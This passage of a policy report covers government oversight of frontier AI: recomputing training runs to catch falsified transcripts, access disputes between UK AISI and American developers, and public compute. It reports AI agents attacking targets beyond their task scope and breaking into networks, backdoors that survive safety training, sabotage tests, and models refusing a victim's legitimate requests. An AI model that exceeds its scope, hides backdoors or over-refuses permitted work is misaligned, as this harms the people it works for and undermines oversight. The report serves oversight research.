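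The two will never match exactly, because small hardware variations make even identical runs drift apart. The overseer therefore measures the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

relative error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖).

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, W₁ is the developer's next checkpoint, Ŵ is the overseer's own result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If the error is larger than hardware noise can explain, the transcript is wrong.

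A dishonest developer could try to invent a false dataset that leads to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues block the known ways of doing this by computing the starting weights and the order of the data from a digital fingerprint of the dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset then produces a completely different order, so the developer can't adjust the data afterwards to fit the weights.

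Choi and colleagues also devised a test that needs less computing, for the stretches of training that the overseer doesn't repeat. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. The overseer runs a sample of each stretch's documents through the neighbouring checkpoints and looks for a jump in how well the model predicts them at the checkpoint just after that stretch. With a 1% sample, the new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

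Choi and colleagues then tried to cheat their own system. In one trial, they secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the data to a single stretch. The memory test missed it because an overseer cannot check for documents it doesn't know about. But the weights had changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining the stretch exposed the mismatch. They concede that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape detection, and that the method cannot yet detect backdoors. This is a serious gap because the poisoning study found that 250 documents are enough to create a backdoor, which is far too few for this method to detect.

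The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model produces its own data during training and the developer cannot commit to that data in advance. This matters more than it did in 2023 because so much of a current model's skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning. The evidence also comes from tiny models. The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and one run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly 80 million times less than the frontier run. The memory effect did grow clearer in larger models, up to one billion parameters.

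A transcript also doesn't help if the developer hides the entire run. Shavit therefore wants AI chips to record fingerprints of the weights in their memory at random moments, so that inspectors can pick chips at random and demand a transcript that accounts for each record. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch any run of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. His estimate assumes that manufacturers build the recording into the chips and that governments track who owns them.

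Developers will not readily hand over their data and weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes similar checks for a public trust that would license training data, notes this difficulty. To address it, Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have agreed on and that has no outside connection. The developer would bring the transcript there, and the overseer would learn only whether it passed.

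Much of this remains to be built. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the US testing centre and industry set up a consortium to prototype verification technology, create hardware testbeds and coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. It also called for new government research programmes on verification.

### Rechecking 1% of a frontier run

If an overseer repeated 1% of the frontier run, and the run was all pretraining, it would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 250 times as much as the largest poisoning run and 13% of what Llama 3.1 405B took. On 5,000 H100 chips, which is within the range of large public machines, this would take about a month and cost around $7 million. Running the memory test on the whole transcript would add about $9 million. For a single model, the two would together cost a fifth of UK AISI's annual budget.

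How much the overseer learns depends on how finely the checkpoints divide the run. If a fraction f of the stretches is false and the overseer repeats s of them at random, it hits at least one false stretch with probability 1 − (1 − f)ˢ. With 1,000 stretches, 1% means repeating ten. If the developer falsified a fifth of the run, the chance of catching it is 89%, but if it falsified only 1%, the chance is about 10%. With 10,000 shorter stretches, the overseer can repeat a hundred for the same money, and the chance of hitting that falsified 1% rises to 63%. The developer pays for the improvement in storage. Shavit notes that a single checkpoint may take up terabytes, so 10,000 of them could fill tens of petabytes. (A false stretch also has to differ enough to show up when the overseer repeats it.)

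The overseer's machines must be able to run the developer's training code, which could be impossible if the developer uses chips it designed itself. Choi and colleagues suggest a workaround. The developer retrains a chosen stretch of the run on its own machines, saving many more checkpoints, and the overseer picks one of the much shorter segments between them to rerun. If the original stretch was a thousandth of the frontier run and the developer divides it into a thousand segments, each segment takes 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $700 of chip time. A dishonest developer would have to hide the falsehood in one of those segments, where it might show up as an abnormal jump in the weights. The overseer would still need enough linked chips to hold the whole model, though only for minutes or hours.

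### What only a frontier run might reveal

All the experiments above used models far too weak to cause concern. People who want overseers to train at level 6 can fairly object that the most worrying behaviour might not appear in models that small. Scaling laws predict how a model's average error in guessing the next token falls as developers add computing power. Shavit wrote in 2023 that such extrapolations could not yet reliably predict what a model would be able to do, and UK AISI's surprise over Zero Energy suggests that the problem remains. Safety findings may also change with size. Souly and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. A team that had tested only small models might have concluded that post-training removes backdoors.

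Reinforcement learning strengthens this objection because it rewards a model for things the model already manages to do occasionally. A small model that gets each step right 70% of the time would finish a 32-step task, such as UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, about once in 90,000 attempts. It would almost never be rewarded for finishing, so it would learn almost nothing from the training. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time would finish more than a quarter of its attempts. If such training also teaches models to ignore the limits of their task, researchers could observe this only in a model that was already capable.

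Writing safety standards also requires knowing what is feasible. If a regulator proposed compulsory data filtering, a developer might reply that it would ruin a frontier model's usefulness to medical researchers. *Deep Ignorance* offers some evidence against that, but the developer could say that results from a model with 6.9 billion parameters prove nothing about a vastly larger one. A regulator that had trained such a model itself, or could point to a publicly built one, would find it easier to judge whether the obstacle was real.

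### Smaller runs and ordered experiments

An overseer can train models of several sizes and see whether a result changes as they grow. In the poisoning study, the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same while computing power rose by a factor of about 470. The frontier run uses 25,000 times as much computing power as the largest of those models, so applying the result to it means extrapolating over a much wider range than the study tested. A richer overseer could narrow that gap with two matched runs at 1% of frontier scale, which would cost about $14 million and leave only a factor of 100 to extrapolate over.

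For reinforcement learning experiments, the overseer can start from a strong open-weight model instead of a small one it trained itself. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months on UK AISI's cyber tasks, so they can complete fairly long tasks some of the time. Reinforcement learning on open-weight models is probably the most useful kind of experiment that public overseers could do more of.

 

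The drawbacks of using an open-weight model are that it retains whatever its developer trained into it and that a few months can make a large difference. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy and Astra succeeded.

The overseer could also order the developer to run the experiment. OpenAI has Astra's checkpoints, its training tasks and the chips. It could change the reward for finishing a task by forbidden means and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the final stage, which would cost far less than training a new model. The overseer would design the experiment and test both the original and the retrained model. UK AISI and the American testing centre have no power to demand this. The Commission's powers under the AI Act cover documents, evaluations and corrective measures, and a court might not read them as including new training experiments.

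Ordered experiments have a weakness in reinforcement learning, where the argument from scale is most persuasive. The overseer would have to trust the developer to carry out the training as instructed, because recomputation can't yet verify this kind of training. Staff on the developer's premises could watch the work, but they would rely on the developer's own systems.

Training its own frontier model would not remove the overseer's dependence. A government model would be trained with different data and rewards, so its behaviour would not explain why Astra attacks targets outside its scope. To test even one possible cause, the government would need to train at least two models, at a cost of about $700 million each, and another for every additional cause.

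Level 6 does seem necessary for one task, studying a behaviour that appears only in models more capable than any company has yet trained. A government that did this would get an early warning, but it would also be the first to create the hazard. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the government could contain the model and whether companies would have built the same thing a few months later anyway.

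### Tasks and the levels they need

The table gives the lowest level at which each task is possible. Where it lists two levels, the overseer needs both.

| Oversight task | Lowest level | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Check how a developer protects its weights and manages risk | 1 | Records and interviews |
| Look for jailbreaks in a public product | 2 | Queries and skilled attackers |
| Measure a closed model's dangerous skills | 3 | A version without safeguards |
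| Look for skills that a closed model hides | 3 | Permission to fine-tune it |
| Measure how further training raises an open-weight model's risk | 4 | Chips and expert training material |
| Retest a safeguard that developers add after pretraining | 4 | A suitable open-weight model |
| Measure the effect of a change in pretraining data | 5 | Matched models, which a partner can train |
| Confirm what went into a pretraining run | 3 and 4 if the developer does most of the recomputing, otherwise 3 and 5 | A full transcript and compatible chips |
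| Find out which part of a frontier model's reinforcement learning caused a behaviour | 3 | Power to order experiments, or a willing developer |
| Study behaviour that appears only beyond today's frontier | 6 | Several frontier-scale runs and very secure containment |

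## What happens when a developer or a foreign government withholds the model

Four of the ten tasks in the table above depend on deeper access to a developer's model. An overseer with no legal right to that access keeps it only while both the developer and the developer's government allow it. In 2026 the American government twice restricted what foreigners could see, and UK AISI did not get access to at least one model it would normally have tested. We can use this case to ask what difference its own model would have made to the institute.

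### American limits on foreign access

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to vetted organisations. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The European Union had to wait for access. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic told the European Commission it needed the American government's permission to share the model.

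On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign staff in the United States, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five senators, describes what followed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everybody. The department did not disclose its security concern, which the senators say was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. It allowed a set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

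An order against all foreign nationals also covers an allied government's safety testers. A minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had access to both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the order had come a few weeks earlier, the institute would have missed them.

The American government was also gaining influence over releases at home. An executive order in early June promised a "voluntary process" for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. By August the White House was approving the lists of organisations that could use the most restricted models, according to anonymous CNBC sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, but those sources disagreed.

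### The British dispute

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI was not among them, though similar American organisations were. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

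In a letter published that month, the institute confirmed that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reports.

Nobody has publicly established why Anthropic held the model back. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarizes the Financial Times story, reports that some British officials suspected an American request but calls the suspicion unconfirmed. Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad. That is consistent with the suspicion, but also with Anthropic being careful after the June order. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

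On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. According to CNA, Politico's sources were an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that the official said it had been "our policy with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The British government's formal statement said only that the institute continued to work closely with the American government and the companies.

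The models were apparently Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Once a model is on sale, British testers can query it like any other customer. An overseer denied such a model before launch therefore drops from level 3 to level 2 and loses the weeks in which its findings could still change the release. Mythos 5.1 was worse for the institute because no customer in Britain could buy it either.

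The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that Britain had been working with the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His wording was careful, because ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. He named one model the institute was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and did not say whether it had ever received Mythos 5.1.

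Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The request probably predates the first story, and neither government has published a start or end date, so 17 days is best read as how long the dispute was in the news. By November UK AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so it had regained access to OpenAI's models.

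If the United States reviews a model first, nobody else may learn what it found. A senator's letter of 26 June (U.S. Senate, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) cites reports that the American testing centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports were right, other countries could not have relied on the centre's results in place of their own tests.

### What the European Union received

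The Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic first proposed this in late May, but the two sides argued for months about the type and scope of access, and the June order complicated the talks. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

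The Commission's statement does not mention the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act and decides whether Anthropic complies with it. ENISA's job is to help Europe defend its networks. The public evidence shows that ENISA obtained one Mythos model five months after the first preview, but gives no sign that the AI Office had access to any Mythos model.

### Would a British frontier model have helped?

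If Britain had finished training its own frontier model in August, UK AISI would have learned no more from it about Mythos 5.1 than about Astra. After the July incident on the open internet, for example, UK AISI investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. It could hardly have investigated that by studying a different model.

A state-built model might have strengthened Britain's position in the negotiations. Britain could have offered American testers access in return, or shown that it could manage without American models. But nothing in the reports suggests that the White House wanted anything of the kind. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan credited conversations between ministers and technology executives around a summit with King Charles.

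Building a British frontier model might even have made it harder for UK AISI to get access to other developers' models. Deeper access includes unreleased models with their safeguards off, and sometimes their reasoning and internals. OpenAI and Anthropic can give UK AISI this access partly because it sells nothing and doesn't train competing models. If engineers in the same government were building a competitor, the companies would have a commercial reason to refuse, and the White House would have another argument for blocking access on their behalf.

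The institute was already useful without a frontier model of its own. Its testers had found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and several other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. The two recommend that the institute do more work that doesn't rely on privileged access, such as research on verification and support for British testing firms. A foreign government can't cut off this work at short notice, but the work also doesn't give the institute access to a withheld model.

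The argument for a home-built model is stronger when the concern is using AI rather than overseeing it. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network in July, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests, according to the senators' letter. Any sufficiently capable model will do for that purpose, so the company did not need to train its own. The British government has promised £1.6 billion for "sovereign" AI, with £500 million to invest in British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. At the earlier exchange rate, the total is about $2.1 billion, or three of the $700 million frontier runs, before salaries and failed experiments.

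### Open-weight models as stand-ins

An overseer could also use an open-weight model as a substitute for the withheld one. How well this would work depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In July 2026, UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The institute's February estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks, 4.7 months, gives a rough idea of what that means in practice. On that trend, a model that trails by L months can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

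2^(L ÷ 4.7),

which is 1.8 for four months and 2.8 for seven. If the withheld model can do a ten-hour task, the stand-in can do one of roughly three and a half to five and a half hours. The gap may well be wider, because the newest closed models had already risen above the trend when UK AISI last checked.

The finding covers only two models and one kind of skill, so the lag in biology, for example, could be quite different. It also goes out of date. By September those two models were two months older, and the stand-in had fallen further behind unless somebody had published a better one.

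Even a much shorter lag can matter. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 in limited release in late June and began releasing Astra about ten weeks later. Sol failed on Zero Energy, but Astra solved it. An overseer using a stand-in to guess whether the next American model would solve Zero Energy would probably have guessed wrong.

Stand-ins are even worse for studying a model's conduct. Sol and Astra differed widely in how often they attacked targets outside their scope, even though they came from the same company. Testing a model from a Chinese developer, with different training, would reveal very little about whether Mythos 5.1 would attack such targets. A regulator also cannot use a stand-in to test the classifiers that Anthropic puts around its own models.

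An open-weight model is still very useful for preparing tests. Engineers can run it through a new cyber range hundreds of times and fix faults, such as a broken router, before they receive the model they need to test. They can also use it to study general questions without anyone's permission. In October 2026, UK AISI published an assessment of data filtering as a safeguard for open-weight protein models. It found that filtering was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning.

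If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match Mythos 5.1's cyber skills between January and April 2027, and nobody will be able to switch that model off. An overseer denied access to Mythos 5.1 can therefore tell hospitals and power companies roughly when to be ready, but not very precisely what to prepare for.

### Compulsory access

If a regulator can't examine a model because it has no legal right to access it, a legislature could create that right. When asked in July 2025 whether it planned to give UK AISI statutory powers, the British government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

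In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act already lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's interface or other technical means. It must give reasons for the demand and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine, which could reach $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales.

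The Commission gained the power to enforce this a month before ENISA got Mythos 5, but its spokesperson attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and Bloomberg's account of the agreement mentions no Article 92 request. The talks had begun months before the Commission could fine anyone. The Mythos agreement is therefore not evidence that Article 92 works, although the threat of a formal demand may have helped to end the talks.

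Such a demand is harder to enforce when the developer is abroad. If the Commission had demanded Mythos 5 in mid-June, Anthropic would have had to break an American export-control order to comply, and managers can go to prison for that. A company in that position will pay the European fine or leave the European market. The Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market, so it may not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the United States could use. In that case, withholding a model from a region's customers would also withhold it from the region's regulator. This does not necessarily make people in the region safer, because an agent can break into their computer systems from anywhere. In September, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

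A legal power to compel access would have been more useful against the September request, which, as far as anyone has reported, was not a legal order. A company with a statutory duty to give UK AISI access could have told the White House that it had no choice. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such duty to weigh against their own government's wishes. Even with a British law in place, the White House could have turned its request into an order.

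### American proposals for compulsory testing

The United States can compel the largest Western developers without these difficulties because they are American companies, and two of them have proposed that it should. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint calls for a compulsory evaluation by the American testing centre before release, but the centre could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. Khan (2026) draws this contrast in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and concludes that OpenAI's version would bind developers only as far as the centre could keep up with them.

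The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would instead require large developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to review by government-licensed private verifiers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists similar duties, and neither its summary nor the bill's supporters describe a compulsory government test. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

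Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to Politico (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to it. A bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, so the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, would have to start again.

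A duty that begins at release also misses a lot. The White House's review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* points out that companies use their best models internally for months before outsiders hear of them. A law could require developers to give access as soon as they start using a model themselves, but the overseer would first have to know that the model exists.

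### When the test is not finished in time

Suppose a law gives the overseer 30 days per model, the period in the executive order, and a team of testers needs three weeks to examine one. If five developers each release six models a year, testing them all takes 90 team-weeks, which two teams could barely complete if the releases were evenly spaced. But releases are unevenly spaced, and Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models on the same day in September. Two teams would have finished only two of them in time, and under OpenAI's proposal the third would have gone on sale unexamined.

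Developers could also use up the testing period by supplying a model late, with a faulty connection, or with too low a limit on queries. Starting the period only when the overseer has working access would solve most of this. Forbidding release until the test is complete would remove the incentive to delay, but an understaffed overseer could then hold up a harmless and useful model for months, and a government could do so deliberately to a company it disliked. After June's sudden cut-off on undisclosed grounds, American developers would have reason to fear such deliberate delays.

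More money would shorten the queue. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a June draft of the American legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre. The bill that a House committee approved later that summer provides a fifth of that. Preparation also shortens each test. UK AISI could put GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy in four days in November because it had already spent five months building the range. An overseer that starts building its tests when the model arrives will miss almost any deadline, whatever its legal rights.

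## Public computers as a source of independent oversight

An overseer with its own chips can retrain open-weight models, run small training experiments and repeat parts of a developer's training run. Neither a developer nor a foreign government can easily stop it. Several governments already own or rent large AI computers, but they set these up mainly for scientists and start-ups, so an overseer usually has to share them.

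In a public compute programme, a ministry or research agency pays for the computing, a university or company runs the machines, and an official body decides who may use them and for how long. Time is allocated in GPU-hours (one AI chip for one hour). An overseer can apply for time project by project, as a university laboratory does, or hold a reserved share and divide it up itself. A reserved share is much more useful in an emergency because if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the overseer needs chips that day and can't wait weeks for a committee to approve its application.

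### Britain's AI Research Resource

The British programme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists two machines: Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. A GH200 combines an H100, the chip in the calculations above, with an ordinary processor. The University of Bristol operates Isambard-AI, and the science ministry, DSIT, pays for it through UKRI, the national research funding agency. The team chose a car park on the edge of the city as the site because it already had enough power (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*). The full machine opened in July 2025.

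Ordinary applicants can ask for up to 10,000 GPU-hours to test an idea, or 20,000 to develop a product. A larger scheme, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered up to 150,000. The 72 models in the poisoning study took about 175,000 GPU-hours at the chip speed assumed earlier, so even the largest grant would have been too small.

UK AISI has a better arrangement. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the British government guaranteed dedicated computing to the institute and to the Sovereign AI Unit, a DSIT team that backs British AI companies. Each decides how to use its share. But the government didn't say how many hours either would get, and it left office in 2026. Because the guarantee is a policy and not a law, a later minister could shrink the institute's share without asking Parliament.

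The roadmap also commits more than £1 billion to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030 (an exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second). The government plans to combine its own supercomputers with rented cloud capacity.

### What Isambard-AI could train

The figure of 21 exaFLOPS overstates the computer's speed for training. It works out at about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, but *Democratizing AI* (2025) gives the chip's peak speed as 0.989 × 10¹⁵ at 16-bit precision, which developers commonly use for training. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues explain that the 21 exaFLOPS are 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast. The remaining factor of two matches the speedup Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. Ordinary pretraining can't use that shortcut, so 10¹⁵ operations a second is a fair round number for each chip's peak in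 training.

Chips never reach their peak in a real training run because they spend much of the time waiting for data. If they average 40% of it, the whole machine delivers

5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in 30 days. Meta achieved about 40% with Llama 3.1, but a public machine may well do worse. The best comparison is Apertus, a Swiss model trained on a public supercomputer with the same type of chip. *Apertus* (2025) reports that its larger version took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and around 6 million GPU-hours, which implies about 31% of the peak. That excludes failures and downtime. Its developers think 4,096 chips could realistically repeat the run in 90 days with such delays included, which implies only 21%. Newer chips don't necessarily help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% once slow restarts are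 included.

The table shows how long Isambard-AI would need for various jobs if nobody else used it. OpenAI and xAI have not published the training compute of GPT-4 and Grok 4, so those two figures are third-party estimates.

| Job | FLOP | Time at 40% of peak | Time at 21% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the poisoning study | 2 × 10²² | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
| Repeating 1% of a frontier run | 5 × 10²⁴ | 27 days | 51 days |
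| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 months | 6.6 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7 years | 14 years |

(If 21% is closer to the truth, the chip costs given above for pretraining experiments would also nearly double.)

Isambard-AI is therefore more than adequate for level 4. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and each of the machine's 1,362 nodes has four chips, each with 96 gigabytes of fast memory. Three nodes are enough to run the model, though further training needs more. The machine is also very good for level 5, where most experiments would take hours or days. Level 6 is out of reach, because training Grok 4 on Isambard-AI would take longer than the five or six years that McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expect the machine to be in service.

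The twentyfold expansion would cut the time needed to train Grok 4 to between four and eight months if all of AIRR could work on a single model. It probably couldn't, because the capacity will be spread over several sites and rented clouds. The gain for training would also be less than twentyfold if the government counts newer chips at a precision below 8-bit. Meanwhile, the roadmap forecasts that frontier AI will need 10,000 times more computing by 2030.

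UK AISI would never have the whole machine. If its share were 10%, or about 545 chips, running at 40% of peak, it could train all 72 models of the poisoning study in two weeks, but repeating 1% of a frontier run would take nearly nine months. The developer would have released the model long before then, and perhaps its successor too. An overseer's share therefore matters at least as much as the size of the machine.

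### Competition for hours

Start-ups ask for far more computing time than AIRR has. In *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), Sovereign AI reported over 200 applications in three months for more than 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI can supply about 4 million GPU-hours a month (5,448 chips × 730 hours), so the applicants asked for about 17 months of the entire machine. Some probably asked for more than they needed, since successful applicants don't pay. Academic demand is also high. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in the machine's first year, with more demand than capacity in every call for applications.

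Sovereign AI responded in June 2026 by doubling the hours for the start-ups it supports. Before that, their access was worth around £20 million a year, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*. At $2 per GPU-hour, £20 million would buy about 13 million hours, or 28% of what Isambard-AI has in a year, so the doubled hours would take up more than half the machine. This is a rough estimate, because officials may have valued an hour differently and some start-ups can use other AIRR machines. Prima Mente, a company that builds models to diagnose dementia, received a million GPU-hours in a single award, equivalent to using the whole of Isambard-AI for over a week.

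UK AISI's guarantee means it doesn't have to compete with each of these applicants, but DSIT could still give start-ups a larger share of the total. A minister can announce new help for British companies at London Tech Week, as happened with the doubling, whereas very few people would notice if a safety experiment ran on fewer chips.

### What UK AISI has run on public machines

When the first part of Isambard-AI opened, an executive at HPE, the American company that supplied it, said it would help UK AISI "train generative AI models at scale", as reported in Labmate Online's *Powerful supercomputer to advance AI research in UK*. The institute does not appear to have published how many hours of computing time it has used since, or what it ran, so the evidence comes mostly from research papers and the university.

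One of the two safety projects in Bristol's account is the poisoning study. Bristol credits the study's main finding to work on Isambard-AI, which could overstate what the public machine contributed. In their acknowledgements, Souly and colleagues thank the Isambard-AI team, and credit Baskerville, a smaller British academic machine, with the experiments on the Pythia models. They don't specify which experiments used Isambard-AI. An Anthropic researcher ran the training from scratch, so Isambard-AI may have handled only some of the smaller experiments.

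The other project is a clearer example of level 5 work. Geodesic Research, a safety research group, worked with UK AISI to find out whether a model behaves worse after reading many stories about dangerous AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

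No developer had to approve this experiment, and its result concerns a choice that every developer makes. According to Bristol, OpenAI has since used Geodesic's synthetic documents in its own experiments. The experiment supports the case for public compute, though a partner again led the work. UK AISI has the chips but may not have enough staff to run such training itself.

Even with more chips, the institute would still depend on developers to test closed models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested three released models and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for sabotage of safety research and found none. Anthropic let them read its models' full reasoning, but they couldn't read GPT-5's. In one comparison, they had to use the released version of Opus 4.5 because they no longer had access to the early version, which they could have kept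 using if they had held its weights.

They also relied on an Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play the users and simulate the computer systems in the test, because it had done best in early trials. With public chips, UK AISI could run an open-weight model as the simulator instead, so Anthropic would no longer supply both the model being tested and part of the test. But the scenarios might be less convincing, making it easier for a model to notice that it was being tested.

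### The American programme

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a partnership that connects American researchers to many different computers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. The partners contribute computing time, data and models in kind (NSF, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, 2025). They include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kelley, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, 2026).

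In September 2026, NSF made the arrangement more permanent by setting up an operations centre. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with a partner in Texas and will receive $35 million over five years. The centre will run a single website for users, coordinate the organisations that provide the machines, and train researchers. NSF will not pay it to buy or run the main hardware, do its own research, or hold competitions to choose new resources. The new money therefore makes existing computers easier to use but adds few chips. Bruch also says the centre supports the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science with AI.

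One of NAIRR's four official goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security, and trust", so independent safety researchers can benefit from it. But neither NSF's announcement of the centre nor Bruch's account mentions reserving a share for CAISI. If CAISI did use NAIRR, some of its computing could be donated by a company whose models it tests, so it would do better to use the machines that federal agencies own.

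### The European programmes

The EU's "AI factories" give European start-ups, companies and researchers time on public supercomputers and help in using them. In July 2026, EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, was developing 19 AI factories, with 13 smaller outposts, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026).

The planned "gigafactories" would be much larger and mostly privately funded. According to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), consortia of companies will build and operate up to seven of them, and EuroHPC and several governments will buy computing time. The Commission hopes for up to €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private investment. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion was committed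 at the launch. Eighteen of the 27 member states have promised a total of about €3 billion, according to a Politico report relayed in Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*.

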